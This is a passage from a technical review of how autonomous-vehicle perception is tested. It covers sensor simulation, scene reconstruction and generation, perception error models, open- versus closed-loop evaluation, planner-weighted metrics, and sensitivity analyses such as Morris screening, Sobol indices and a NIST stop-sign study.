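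For lidar, the simulator sends a virtual ray for each laser pulse and returns the distance to the first surface the ray hits. Real pulses do not always come back. Haghighi and colleagues give a typical range of about 50 metres for surfaces that reflect 10% of the light, and 120 metres for surfaces that reflect 80%. A simple simulator that returns every pulse would therefore show the detector a dark car at 100 metres that a real sensor would probably miss.

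Neural networks can correct some of these faults. Some are trained on real scans to predict which lidar pulses will not return. Others make rendered images look like real recordings. They are usually trained without matched pairs of rendered and real images. Their training only makes the translated images resemble real ones as a group, so the network may alter a small, distant pedestrian while the ground truth stays the same.

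Simulation is also limited by the number of virtual places available, because people have to build them. *Testing the Safety of Self-driving Vehicles by Simulating Perception and Prediction* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reports that CARLA originally had two towns with 4.3 kilometres of drivable road.

### Reconstructing a recorded drive

Reconstruction starts from the recordings of a real drive and turns them into a three-dimensional scene. A neural radiance field (NeRF) is a network trained on the images of one scene. For any point in space and any viewing direction, it returns a colour and a density. Gaussian splatting replaces the network with a very large number of coloured, semi-transparent blobs, which a computer can draw much faster. In both methods, the colour of a pixel is a sum over the points or blobs along its line of sight, nearest first:

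C = Σ cᵢ αᵢ (1 − α₁)(1 − α₂)…(1 − αᵢ₋₁)

Here cᵢ is the colour of the i-th point or blob and αᵢ is its opacity, from 0 to 1. If a line of sight passes through mist of opacity 0.2 and then meets a red car of opacity 0.9, the mist supplies 20% of the pixel's colour and the car supplies 0.8 × 0.9 = 72%. A training program adjusts the scene until the rendered images match the recorded ones.

A reconstructed scene looks like the real street because its colours come from that street. The tester can move the virtual camera, remove a vehicle or add one. NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop benchmark, makes dangerous changes to reconstructed nuScenes scenes to test camera-based planners. *CriticalScenes* (2026) builds collision courses from ordinary recordings and provides examples of how to avoid the collision, which developers can use for training. Weather and time of day are harder to change because the recorded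 sunlight and shadows are part of the colours.

Image quality falls when the virtual camera leaves the recorded path. The recordings constrain the scene only along the real cameras' lines of sight, and many arrangements of blobs that reproduce the recorded images look wrong from the side. In *Extrapolated Urban View Synthesis Benchmark*, Han, Jia and colleagues (2024) collected real images from off-path positions and found that the quality of Gaussian splatting dropped significantly there. In *DriveSplat* (2025), a shift of one metre caused visible faults in the road markings rendered by an older method. The paper's own method did better at one and two metres, but all the methods performed about equally at five metres, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of rendering views so far from the recordings.

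A lane change moves the camera about 3.5 metres from the recorded path, so tests of evasive manoeuvres depend on the views that these methods render worst. A test in which the car only brakes stays close to that path.

Image scores can disagree with each other, and they do not establish whether a reconstruction is good enough for a perception test. In one scene of *XLD* (2024), a dataset for testing views from neighbouring lanes, the reconstruction method UC-NeRF came closest to the true image pixel by pixel (29.6 decibels, against 28.6 for EmerNeRF). But on a score that compares features extracted by a neural network, its distance from the true image was more than twice EmerNeRF's (0.355 against 0.139). A paired test is needed to find out whether a pedestrian detector would respond to the reconstruction as it does to a real photograph.

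### Generating scenes that nobody recorded

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images. To generate an image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, and text, a map or a layout of boxes can guide the result. A world model generates the next frames of a drive from the previous frames and the car's own action. The frames can therefore change with each steering command, as a closed-loop test requires. Testers can use these methods to generate scenes that no fleet has recorded and no artist has built, such as Waymo's simulated tornado and elephant.

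Ground truth is less certain when a network generates the image, because no program places pedestrians at known coordinates. Some image generators that Haghighi and colleagues review work in two stages. One network produces a layout that marks which pixels belong to road, cars or people, and another turns the layout into an image. The layout can serve as ground truth only if the image matches it. If the second network produces a bush where the layout has a pedestrian, a detector that correctly reports no pedestrian there will be counted as having missed one.

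Generated video can also be inconsistent from frame to frame or between viewpoints. *Drive2Gauss* (2026) generates colour images, depth and motion, and builds from them a Gaussian scene that the tester can view from several positions. This keeps the scene consistent, but shifting the camera again causes problems. When the paper moved the front camera sideways by one, two and four metres, all the methods it compared got worse with distance. On a score that compares the rendered video with real driving video, its own method was ahead at one and two metres but fell behind a competitor at four, with 1,025 against 957 (lower is better). The score measures how realistic a video looks and does not check whether the geometry is right.

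| Method | What the tester can change | Where the ground truth comes from | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game engine | Anything in the model, including weather and light | The model itself, exactly | Simplified light and materials, few places |
| Reconstruction | Viewpoint, and which vehicles appear and how they move | The labels of the recording, plus any inserted objects | Poor images away from the recorded path |
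| Generation | Anything that a text, map or layout can specify | The requested layout, if the image follows it | Content may differ from the request or between frames |

### Simulating the errors instead of the sensors

A planner receives a list of objects and processes it the same way whether it came from a camera or a random number generator. A perception error model can therefore replace the real sensors and perception network in simulation. It takes the true list of objects W and returns W + E, where E imitates the errors of the real sensors and network.

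Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, built such models for the perception software of Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Their procedure was as follows:

1. Replay the 1,000 scenes of nuScenes through Apollo's perception software and store its output next to the human labels, which exist for every half second.
2. Match each detection to a labelled object. The team allowed a distance of up to 10 metres, so a box 9 metres from the true car counts as a detection with a large position error, where a stricter rule would count a miss and a false alarm.
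3. Sort the objects by direction (in sectors of 30 degrees), distance (in rings of 10 metres) and how much of them is visible (in four levels).
4. For each combination, estimate how often a detected object is still detected at the next time step, and how often a missed one is detected again. These two probabilities fix both the miss rate and how long misses last.
5. For each combination, fit a normal distribution to the position errors. It has five parameters: the average error in distance, the average error in direction, the spread of each and the correlation between them.
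6. Smooth the values across neighbouring sectors and rings, because some contain few objects or none.
7. In the simulated drive, draw at each step whether the planner receives an object, and if so, shift its position by a random error from the fitted distribution.

Suppose a pedestrian stands 40 metres straight ahead. If the model draws a distance error of 5% and a direction error of 2 degrees, the planner receives a position 42 metres away and about 1.5 metres to the side. That sideways shift can make a person in the lane appear to be on the pavement.

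The team fitted one model to a front camera, one to lidar and one to all sensors together, and ran each 500 times in three scenarios. With the camera model, the car came within one metre of the pedestrian or vehicle in 99.2% of the runs with a jaywalking pedestrian, 61.6% of those behind a slower vehicle and 59.0% of those that combined the two. The car never came that close with the other two models.

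In the jaywalking scenario, the camera model detected the pedestrian about as often as the others, but its position errors were so large that the planner did not recognise the coming collision. Comparing detection rates would have missed this problem. Adding a slow vehicle made the scene safer because the car drove more slowly. These results apply to one camera and one version of Apollo, and the generous matching distance probably contributed to the large position errors.

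### Why runs of misses matter

Two detectors that each miss a pedestrian in 10% of frames can differ greatly in how dangerous they are. A car travelling at 30 km/h, as in the earlier example, needs 19.1 metres to stop. If a pedestrian appears 30 metres ahead and the camera delivers ten frames per second, the detector has fourteen frames in which to detect her in time. Assuming that a single detection is enough to start braking and that the tracker continues to track her afterwards, the car fails to stop in time only if the detector misses her in all fourteen frames.

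If misses are independent, the probability is 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion. Now let s be the probability that a miss follows a miss, and keep the overall miss rate at 10%. The probability of fourteen misses in a row is 0.1 × s¹³:

| Chance that a miss follows a miss | Average length of a run of misses | Chance of missing all fourteen frames |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (independent) | 1.1 frames | 1 in 100 trillion |
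| 50% | 2 frames | 1 in 82,000 |
| 80% | 5 frames | 1 in 180 |
| 95% | 20 frames | 1 in 19 |

Real missed detections tend to occur in several consecutive frames because their causes last. If a perception system misses a pedestrian because a van half hides her and her coat is dark, both conditions will usually still hold a tenth of a second later.

The result also depends on the tracker. The one used by Schreier and colleagues requires four consecutive detections, so each miss restarts the count. With such a tracker, the car has a 0.8% chance of reacting too late even when misses are independent, and a 7.0% chance when they come in runs of 20 frames. A 10% miss rate is therefore harmless only if the tracker tolerates gaps.

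*Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) shows the same effect in simulated traffic lights that adjust to the vehicles detected by passing automated cars. The control program received a similar number of detected vehicles on average with random and realistic misses, but the realistic misses misled it more. A car following a truck detects nothing in front of the truck, so the program treats that stretch of road as empty for as long as the car stays behind it. When misses are random, other detections nearby and moments later fill the gap.

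### An early version from Uber, and the limits of error models

In 2020, Wong and colleagues, mostly at Uber's self-driving unit, trained a network to predict what the real perception and prediction software would output for a given scene, using only a map and the road users' bounding boxes and paths. A test engineer can sketch such a scene in minutes. At the time, most large companies tested their planners with perfect object lists or simple random noise.

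To measure how realistic the substitute was, the team ran a planner on the real software's output and again on the simulated output, and compared the scenarios that ended in a collision:

| Simulated perception | Share of collisions reproduced | False collisions per 100 real ones |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 58.2% | about 10 |
| Simple random noise | 92.7% | about 170 |
| Learned from the whole scene | 74.3% | about 14 |

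The last column is derived from the paper's figures for the share of collisions reproduced and the overlap between the two sets of collision scenarios. Testing with perfect perception missed more than two fifths of the collisions. Simple noise reproduced nearly all of them but also produced more false collisions than there were real ones. The learned model still missed a quarter of the real collisions, so finding no collisions with it would not have shown that the planner was safe.

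An error model can reproduce only the kinds of error in the data it was fitted to, so, like cross-validation, it cannot test unrecorded conditions such as snow. Smoothing can also hide gaps in the data. In the model of Piazzoni and colleagues, a sector where no object ever appeared still receives a miss rate, averaged from neighbouring sectors. The network from Uber can produce false alarms, but their model cannot because it only alters objects that exist, so it cannot test whether the car brakes for an object that isn't there.

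Retraining the perception network changes its errors, so the developer must refit the error model for each new version. The error model also requires a planner that accepts a list of objects, which rules out fully end-to-end systems.

Piazzoni and colleagues consider an error model valid only if the car behaves the same with it as with the real perception system. For a model fitted to real data, checking this requires physical tests. They settle for a weaker check that the simulated errors have the same size and distribution as the measured ones.

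### Why open-loop and closed-loop results disagree

In an open-loop test, every new frame puts the car back on the recorded path. If a planner drifts 10 centimetres to the right every second, its error in each frame is tiny. In a closed-loop test the drift accumulates, so after ten seconds the car is a metre off course and its camera images no longer resemble those the planner trained on. Guan and colleagues list other reasons why open-loop and closed-loop results differ. Open-loop scoring often penalises a safe path because the human driver chose another, and the other road users cannot react to the car. Closed-loop results also depend on the controller, the simulated vehicle and chance events in traffic.

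KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) shows how badly the distance from a human driver's path can mislead when used to judge a plan. In its example, the human drove straight on at 100 km/h. A plan that stays in the lane but slows to 70 km/h has an average error of 18.75 metres. A plan that keeps the speed but swerves 1.8 metres to the right, off the road, has an error of 0.90 metres, so it appears twenty times better.

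*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updates to driving planners, shows the consequences for release decisions. It compared twelve updated versions of the planner PlanTF with the original, and all twelve scored lower on all four closed-loop measures. A release check based on average path error would have approved six of them. In one case, the path error over eight seconds improved by 1.5 metres while the closed-loop score fell from 0.528 to 0.454.

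Open-loop error still distinguished better updates from worse ones in that study, but it did not show whether any of them improved on the original. Across the twelve versions, the changes in the two scores had a rank correlation of 0.77. When the improvement had to exceed its statistical uncertainty, the eight-second error check approved two versions instead of six. Only some of the closed-loop losses were statistically clear, including three among the seven versions that at least one path-error check approved.

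Open-loop scores that count collisions avoid the worst of these problems, and they matched closed-loop rankings well in the comparison by Wang and colleagues described earlier. One exception was SafeDrive, which had the best open-loop scores of eight systems for avoiding collisions and staying on the road, and ranked third overall, but came fifth in the closed-loop test. The paper attributes this to penalties for driving too slowly, so part of the disagreement comes from what the scores reward. Another system, Hydra-NeXt, scored 65.9 under one set of closed-loop rules and 73.9 under another, mainly because the rules treat slow driving differently.

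*iPad* (2025) compared 20 versions of one end-to-end network, saved at different points late in training, and found that versions with better open-loop collision scores tended to drive worse in closed loop. The paper suggests that this is because recorded road users do not react to the car, whereas those in the closed-loop simulator do. The 20 versions probably differed little, so the result is better evidence about comparing similar systems than about telling good systems from bad ones.

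### Weighting errors by their effect on the planner

A closed-loop run takes the planner into account automatically, but it is slow. Planner-weighted metrics try to obtain the same information from recorded scenes. The best known, planning KL-divergence (PKL), runs a planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measures how far its plans differ. For each future moment t and possible position x of the car, the planner gives a probability p, and

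PKL = Σₜ Σₓ p(x, t | true) · ln [ p(x, t | true) / p(x, t | detected) ].

A PKL of 0 means the errors did not change the plan. Suppose that, given the true objects, the planner brakes with probability 0.9 and drives on with probability 0.1. If the detector misses a pedestrian and the probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8, the PKL is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.8) = 1.15. If it misses a distant parked car and the probabilities become 0.88 and 0.12, the PKL is 0.002.

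*Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) compared PKL with a score that weights objects by distance, collision course and time to collision, the approach behind the safety-weighted recall described earlier. On 894 moments from nuScenes, with cars as the only objects, the two had a rank correlation of 0.32. The correlation rose to 0.60 when the researchers deleted correct detections near the ego vehicle and kept only scenes with at most four cars.

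One scene at a junction shows how PKL can mislead. The team deleted the nearest car from a detector's output, an obviously dangerous error. The safety-weighted recall fell from 0.998 to 0.720, as it should, but PKL improved from 3.7 to 3.3. Without that car, the planner chose a path closer to the one it would have taken with perfect information. PKL measures how errors affect one particular planner in one scene, and the effects of two errors can cancel out.

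Schreier and colleagues also advise against relying on planner-based metrics alone. In their simulated drives, the nuScenes detection score, which needs no planner, predicted driving performance better than average precision did. The score combines average precision with errors in the position, orientation and other properties of detected boxes.

A perception system can have a high detection score and still cause a collision. Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023), in *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, searched for perception errors that make a simulated car crash while keeping the detection score as high as possible. One missed detection among 390 and position errors averaging 6 centimetres caused a crash in a left turn, although the detection score for that drive was 0.98 out of 1. Most of the crashes they found had higher detection scores than 99% of a leading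 detector's results on real nuScenes scenes.

The team also tried a version of the score that penalises the longest run of misses. This discouraged long gaps, but the search then found collisions caused by small, badly timed position errors. Such cases are rare among possible errors, since small random changes to them usually prevented the crash. Before the search, the team had drawn 100 random sets of errors per scenario from an error model and tuned the system until none caused a collision, but random sampling on that scale had missed the dangerous combinations.

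### How companies use simulation

Companies publish little about their test programmes, so interviews are a useful source. For *In the Driver's Seat*, Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium, for about an hour each. Six of the companies have more than 10,000 employees. The team recruited seven of the practitioners through existing contacts, and none of the nine worked in the United States. The study reports what the practitioners said, and the team did not inspect any tests.

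The interviewees use simulation to test large numbers of scenarios and rare or dangerous ones. They then test on real computers, in real vehicles, on closed tracks and on public roads, and return to simulation when the software changes. None of these stages replaces another. Two interviewees wanted to move more tests into simulation because physical tests are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous.

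The interviewees thought that how realistic a simulator must be depends on its purpose. A simulator that is good enough for testing a planner may be useless for testing perception, which they considered particularly hard to simulate. They said that lighting, shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour are costly or difficult to reproduce. Gaussian splatting helps, but in their experience it still has trouble with materials, reflections and objects that change shape. One interviewee said that lists of objects were often enough for older, rule-based systems, while learned systems increasingly need full sensor data. Song and colleagues found no established method for deciding when a simulated scenario is realistic enough.

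After simulation, developers compress the network to fit into a car's computer, for example by storing its weights less precisely or removing some of them. One interviewee reported that the compressed network may behave differently from the version tested during development. It is therefore a new system under test, and the companies run their simulations again.

AlpaSim, an open simulator from the chip company NVIDIA, addresses part of this problem. It renders new camera images after each action of the car. The research group KE:SAI describes a public competition that it runs on AlpaSim with NVIDIA and the University of Hong Kong's OpenDriveLab. Competing systems must fit into 16 gibibytes of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every tenth of a second, because entrants in an earlier open-loop competition had gained points with networks too large or too slow for a vehicle. The organisers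 run the official tests themselves, on thousands of unpublished scenes from ten countries, and limit the number of submissions. These rules also reduce the leakage that repeated submissions cause in public test sets.

General Motors uses simulation partly to study drivers. *How General Motors is simulating its way to autonomous driving* (2026), an Associated Press report in The Vindicator, describes a real Cadillac surrounded by a 360-degree artificial scene, in which the company records volunteers' eye movements, sweating and other reactions. General Motors plans to sell a system in 2028 that lets drivers take their eyes off the road. The simulator can show how people behave in such a car, but measuring their reactions does not test whether the car's cameras and networks detect a pedestrian.

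## Sensitivity analysis of perception under changed conditions

A simulator lets testers change fog, light and clothing, but they still have to work out which of these factors affect the network's output most. Sensitivity analysis can estimate how much of the variation in that output is due to each factor, which helps developers decide which data to collect next or where to set the limits of the ODD.

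Consider an invented pedestrian detector on a road where half of all drives take place in fog and half at night, independently of each other. Its miss rates are:

| | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Fog | 0.10 | 0.50 |

### One factor at a time

The simplest method is to start from a baseline, here a clear day, and change one factor at a time, resetting each before changing the next. For d factors it needs at least d + 1 runs, where a run means measuring the miss rate under one set of conditions. In the example, three runs show that the miss rate is 0.02 on a clear day, and that fog adds 0.08 and night adds 0.04. If these effects added up, the miss rate for fog at night would be 0.02 + 0.08 + 0.04 = 0.14. The true value is 0.50. The extra 0.36 is an interaction, an effect that appears only when both factors change.

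Varying one factor at a time explores little of the space of possible conditions. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, illustrate this by treating three factors as the sides of a cube, with the baseline at its centre. Moving one factor to its limit reaches the middle of a face but never a corner, so all the tested points lie within the largest sphere that fits inside the cube, which takes up about half of the volume. With ten factors, the equivalent sphere takes up 0.25%, so more than 99.75% of the possible conditions remain unexplored.

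Modellers keep using the method partly because it is easy to interpret. If only one factor changed, it must have caused the change in the output. The method is sound if the factors' effects are known to be additive. A local analysis can also be enough when an engineer adjusts one value around a known operating point, as *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) does to set a speed threshold.

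### Full factorial designs and Morris screening

A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels. With d factors at L levels each, it needs L^d runs, which is four in the example. The tester can then average the effect of fog over day and night, (0.08 + 0.44)/2 = 0.26, and the effect of night over clear air and fog, (0.04 + 0.40)/2 = 0.22. The drawback is the number of runs, since twelve factors at three levels need 531,441.

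Morris screening repeats the one-at-a-time method from several random starting points. For a starting point x and a step Δ in factor j, it computes the elementary effect

Eⱼ = [f(x + Δ in factor j) − f(x)] / Δ.

The tester then calculates two figures for each factor, the average size of its elementary effects (μ*) and their standard deviation (σ). A factor with a small μ* has little effect. A large σ means that the effect depends on the starting point, either because the factor interacts with another or because the response is curved. If half of the starting points in the example are at night, fog has effects of 0.08 and 0.44, so its μ* is 0.26 and its σ is 0.18. Night has a μ* of 0.22 and the same σ. Both σ values would be zero if the effects of fog and night added up.

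The method needs r(d + 1) runs for d inputs and r starting points. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, give 4 to 10 as the usual range for r. In their example of a simple river flooding model with eight inputs, 45 runs were enough to discard three of the inputs. The main danger is discarding an input by mistake. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) describes an adaptive version that uses extra runs on the inputs that look unimportant.

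### Sobol indices

Variance-based analysis assigns each factor a share of the variance of the output Y. The first-order Sobol index of factor i is

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

E[Y | Xᵢ] is the average output when factor i has a fixed value and all the others vary. The index is the fraction by which the variance would shrink, on average, if the factor stopped varying. The total index adds every interaction in which the factor takes part. For independent factors it equals

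Sₜᵢ = E[Var(Y | all factors except Xᵢ)] / Var(Y).

In the example, the average miss rate is 0.17 and the variance of the four rates is 0.0371. The average is 0.30 in fog and 0.04 in clear air. The variance of these two values is 0.0169, so the first-order index of fog is 0.0169/0.0371 = 0.46. The average is 0.28 at night and 0.06 by day, which gives night a first-order index of 0.33. The interaction between fog and night accounts for the remaining 0.22 (the three shares add up to 1 before rounding). The total indices are 0.67 for fog and 0.54 for night. Their sum exceeds 1 because both include the interaction.

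When factors vary continuously, testers must estimate the indices from random samples. The standard method needs n(d + 2) runs, where n is the size of the initial sample. Iooss and Lemaître report that estimating a single index with 10% uncertainty can take 10,000 runs. *Application of sensitivity analysis in building energy simulations* (2012) puts the minimum for a model with 12 inputs at 14,000 runs, about a hundred times as many as a Morris analysis needs.

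| Method | Runs for d factors | Six factors | Twelve factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | d + 1 | 7 | 13 |
| Morris, 10 starting points | 10(d + 1) | 70 | 130 |
| Sobol, initial sample of 1,000 | 1,000(d + 2) | 8,000 | 14,000 |
| Full factorial, three levels | 3^d | 729 | 531,441 |

When there are few factors, each with few levels, evaluating the full grid takes less computation than random sampling and provides all the results needed to compute the sensitivity indices at those levels.

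Besides missing interactions, one-at-a-time tests can flag effects that are due to chance. In *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic*, Le Maitre and Prorok (2020) used both one-at-a-time tests and a Sobol analysis to study how differences between cars' driving software affected lane changes, acceleration and throughput in simulated motorway traffic. The simulation did not include perception. One-at-a-time tests of 11 parameters found a strong effect of the cars' target speeds and weaker effects of three other parameters. A Sobol analysis with 36,000 points gave target speed an index of about 0.95 and did not confirm the weaker effects. Some of these were probably due to chance, because testing 11 parameters against three outputs takes 33 tests, and one or two false positives would be expected at a 5% significance level.

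### The NIST stop-sign study

In *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026) at NIST, the US standards institute, used a full factorial design to test camera perception. They tested five detectors, all trained on COCO, a general image dataset: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. In the CARLA simulator, a car approached a stop sign at a constant 30 mph (48.29 km/h).

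The detectors had to recognise the sign before the car came too close to stop comfortably. The stopping distance in metres is

sd = s·r/3.6 + s²/(250·f),

where s is the speed in km/h, r the reaction time in seconds and f the friction coefficient. With a reaction time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), the formula gives 13.4 + 12.4 = 25.8 metres. The tests use a nearly identical 25.55 metres. On wet asphalt with f = 0.25 the distance would be 50.7 metres, but the team kept the dry value even in simulated rain. The criterion is therefore too lenient for the rain tests.

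At each distance the team averaged the confidences of the five detectors, counting any value below 0.20 as zero. The group passed if the average reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign and stayed above it from then on. Because the threshold applies to the average, the group fails if four detectors report 0.90 and the fifth misses the sign, which gives an average of 0.72. The team adds that 0.75 suits their scenario and is not a universal safety benchmark.

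The first experiment varied cloud, rain, fog, the sun's compass direction and the sun's height, each at three levels. For example, fog was set to 0%, 33% or 67%, and the sun was 10 degrees below the horizon, 23 degrees above it or 57 degrees above it. The sign had four conditions: fully visible, slightly hidden by an ambulance, moderately hidden by an ambulance, or camouflaged by a fire truck behind it. Together, these settings give 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenarios.

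Fog density and the height of the sun had the strongest effects among the weather factors. YOLOv8's average confidence fell as fog increased, regardless of what blocked the sign, and the standard deviation was highest in dense fog with the sun below the horizon. The team ranked the factors from curves and heatmaps. It did not compute Sobol indices, which would show each factor's share of the output variance, although its grid contains the necessary data.

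A second experiment of 1,056 scenarios extended the weather to the simulator's full range. It also added more obstructions, including trees, bushes, poles, graffiti and printed patches designed to mislead a detector. The paper reports that the group passed in "a significant portion" of all scenarios but gives no count. It describes eight failures in detail:

| What hid or altered the sign | Weather and light | Average confidence at 25.55 m | Confidence stays above 0.75 from about |
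|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Clear day | 0 | 13.5 m |
| Ambulance | Rainy night | 0 | 12.5 m |
| Ambulance | Rainy day | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| Ambulance | Cloudy night, rain and fog | 0 | 11–12 m |
| Tree | Overcast, heavy rain, fog, low sun | 0.70 | 8 m |
| Changed colour, texture and contrast | Clear, high sun | 0.40 | 8 m |
| Changed colour, texture and contrast | Clear, sun 10° below the horizon | 0.40 | 8 m |
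| Changed colour, texture and contrast | Fog, low sun | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the first four rows, the ambulance delayed recognition by at least 12 metres on a clear day, and the worst weather added only about 2 metres. With the altered sign, however, fog and low sun together cut the confidence at 25.55 metres from 0.40 to 0.02. Confidence also fluctuated in several runs. In the scenario with the tree, it rose above 0.75 at 19.55 metres and then dropped, which could lead a planner to stop braking.

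### When all the detectors agree

The team also drove a real car towards a stop sign twice, with a person standing in front of the sign. At 10 mph, the stopping distance is about 6 metres. The average confidence passed 0.75 at about 28 metres, fell from 0.85 to 0.15 at about 10 metres and recovered at about 7 metres. At 25 mph, the stopping distance is just under 20 metres. The average stayed near zero until the car was closer than that, and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

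Vassilev and colleagues use the standard deviation of the five detectors' confidences as a substitute for uncertainty, which is hard to measure directly. This works when some detectors recognise the sign and others do not. For example, four confidences of 0.90 and one of zero have a standard deviation of 0.36. In the 25 mph drive, however, all five detectors missed the sign, so the confidences and their standard deviation were all zero, and an alarm triggered by disagreement would not have gone off.

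The authors recognise this and treat a low average combined with a low standard deviation as indicating systemic failure. That helps in a test, where the tester knows there is a sign, but on the road five confidences of zero are also the correct output when there is no sign. Detectors that learned from the same images may well share blind spots, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

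The two real drives show that late recognition and sudden losses of confidence also happen with a real camera. The paper concludes that the drives confirm the simulated findings, but they do not test the main result, because they differed in speed and the team did not vary fog or light.

The authors name several other limits. The tests cover only one type of object. CARLA's images are not photorealistic, its weather is simplified, and its cameras produce no motion blur at speed. The stopping formula ignores most of the vehicle's dynamics. Because the team tested all combinations, it could not add factors or use finer steps, and the authors recommend random sampling or a targeted search instead.

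### Sensitivity analysis of the simulator itself

Developers can also vary the settings of a simulated sensor to find out which parts of it need to be accurate. *A Sensitivity Analysis Approach for Evaluating a Radar Simulation for Virtual Testing* (2020) applies this method to an early radar model. Ngo, Bauer and Resch recorded a car driving a figure of eight in front of a stationary radar and reproduced the drive in CARLA. The system under test, a clustering program, then located the car separately from the real and the simulated radar detections. The output of the analysis was the distance between the two results.

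The team varied six settings, including antenna gain, noise and the system's overall signal loss. It used the Fourier amplitude sensitivity test (FAST), varying each setting at its own frequency and looking for those frequencies in the output. No setting dominated the results. The settings interacted strongly throughout, so the team concluded that none of the six could be neglected.

That conclusion rests on only 390 simulated drives, or 65 per setting, so part of the apparent interaction could be estimation error. The ranking also changed with the choice of output. The detection probability setting had a large effect on the smallest distance during a drive, while signal loss had a large effect on the average and largest distances. The authors suspected that they had set too wide a range for signal loss (0 to 20 decibels), which would inflate its index.

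### Surrogate models

A surrogate is a simple formula or small network that approximates a computationally demanding simulation. Testers fit it to a limited number of simulation runs and can then evaluate it millions of times with very little computation. Iooss and Lemaître fitted a surrogate to 100 runs of their flood model for the remaining five inputs. The Sobol indices they calculated from the surrogate were within about four percentage points of those they calculated from 70 million runs of the model itself.

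For vehicles, most of the cost lies in rendering images and running the network on them. Joshi, Hsieh and colleagues (2022), in *GAS*, replace this part first. One of their examples is a farm vehicle that steers between two rows of crops by camera:

1. Place the vehicle at 121 combinations of heading and distance from the centre line.
2. Render 350 images at each, with random crops, growth stages and lighting, and run the perception network on them.
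3. Fit a perception error model that gives the average and spread of the network's errors for any heading and distance.
4. Combine this model with the vehicle's steering and motion, and run the combination at 624 chosen points.
5. Fit a polynomial with 70 terms that predicts the vehicle's next position and heading. The method for choosing the points and terms is called generalized polynomial chaos.

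The 42,350 images took 8.5 hours, while a direct simulation of 1,000 drives with 100 steps each needed 100,000 images and took 19.5 hours. Across five examples, including cars and aircraft, the surrogate estimated the probability of staying in a safe state 3.7 times faster on average.

The average gain for sensitivity analysis was a factor of 1.4, but this is less useful than it appears because the comparison excludes the time spent collecting images, and the computing time for the farm vehicle fell only from 9.5 to 6.2 seconds. Joshi and colleagues also checked the indices only against their own simplified vehicle model, because the original model has different inputs. The largest error in that check was 0.06.

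These indices describe how the vehicle's next movement depends on its current position and heading. They do not rank lighting or crop type, because the error model merges all such conditions into random noise. To learn whether fog or darkness matters more, a tester would have to keep both as inputs to the surrogate. A polynomial also smooths over abrupt changes, such as a detector failing beyond a certain fog density.

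### Artificial corruption of recorded data

Testers can also change conditions without a simulated world. A program adds fog, snow, noise or blur to recorded images, usually at five levels of severity. The original labels still apply, so testers can compare many networks with little extra work.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, checked how well tests on artificially corrupted images predict performance in real bad weather. They took networks trained on Cityscapes to label every pixel of a street scene, and scored each one on Cityscapes images with 15 artificial corruptions at medium severity and on ACDC, a collection of real photographs taken in fog, rain and snow and at night. The networks' average scores under the artificial corruptions had a correlation of 0.759 with their scores on ACDC.

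The match varied greatly between conditions:

| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.349 means that scores in artificial fog account for about 12% of the differences between networks in real fog. Scores in artificial frost correlated more strongly with scores in real fog than scores in artificial fog did. These correlations also compare only the ranking of networks, so a network's score could fall much further in real snow than in artificial snow even if the ranking were identical.

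Lidar has its own set of corruptions. The Robo3D benchmark has eight, including fog, snow, wet ground, missing beams and interference between sensors. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) summarises the results as a mean corruption error, which compares a network with a fixed baseline network:

mCE = (1/8) Σᵢ [ Σₗ (1 − Aᵢₗ) / Σₗ (1 − Bᵢₗ) ]

Aᵢₗ is the network's accuracy under corruption i at severity l, and Bᵢₗ is the baseline's. If a network makes 40% fewer errors than the baseline under seven corruptions and twice as many in fog, its mCE is (7 × 0.6 + 2.0)/8 ≈ 0.78, so the network appears clearly better than the baseline even though it is much worse in fog.

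Some tests mix different corruptions before scoring. *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2026) applies one of six corruptions at severity 4 to each recorded frame and computes a single average precision over all frames. Its training method raised the score for cars on KITTI from 62.17 to 67.10 with one detector and from 61.03 to 64.35 with another. The combined score does not show whether the detectors improved under all six corruptions or only some.

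Most corruption tests also change one sensor at a time. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) points out that earlier methods corrupted either the camera or the lidar, although severe weather can affect both at once. Its tests add fog, snow or motion blur to both sensors at the same severity. A system that copes with the loss of either sensor may fail when both degrade, so the earlier tests risk the same error as the prediction of 0.14 for fog at night.

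### Ranges, frequencies and correlated factors

A Sobol index depends on both the detector and the conditions the tester assumed. In the example, if fog occurs in 10% of drives instead of 50%, the index of night falls from 0.33 to 0.14, while the index of fog rises to 0.58 and the interaction to 0.28, even though the detector and its four miss rates have not changed. A developer who reads the indices as properties of the network could conclude that night driving needs little attention in one country and a lot in another. Testers should therefore publish the ranges and frequencies they assumed for the conditions along with the indices.

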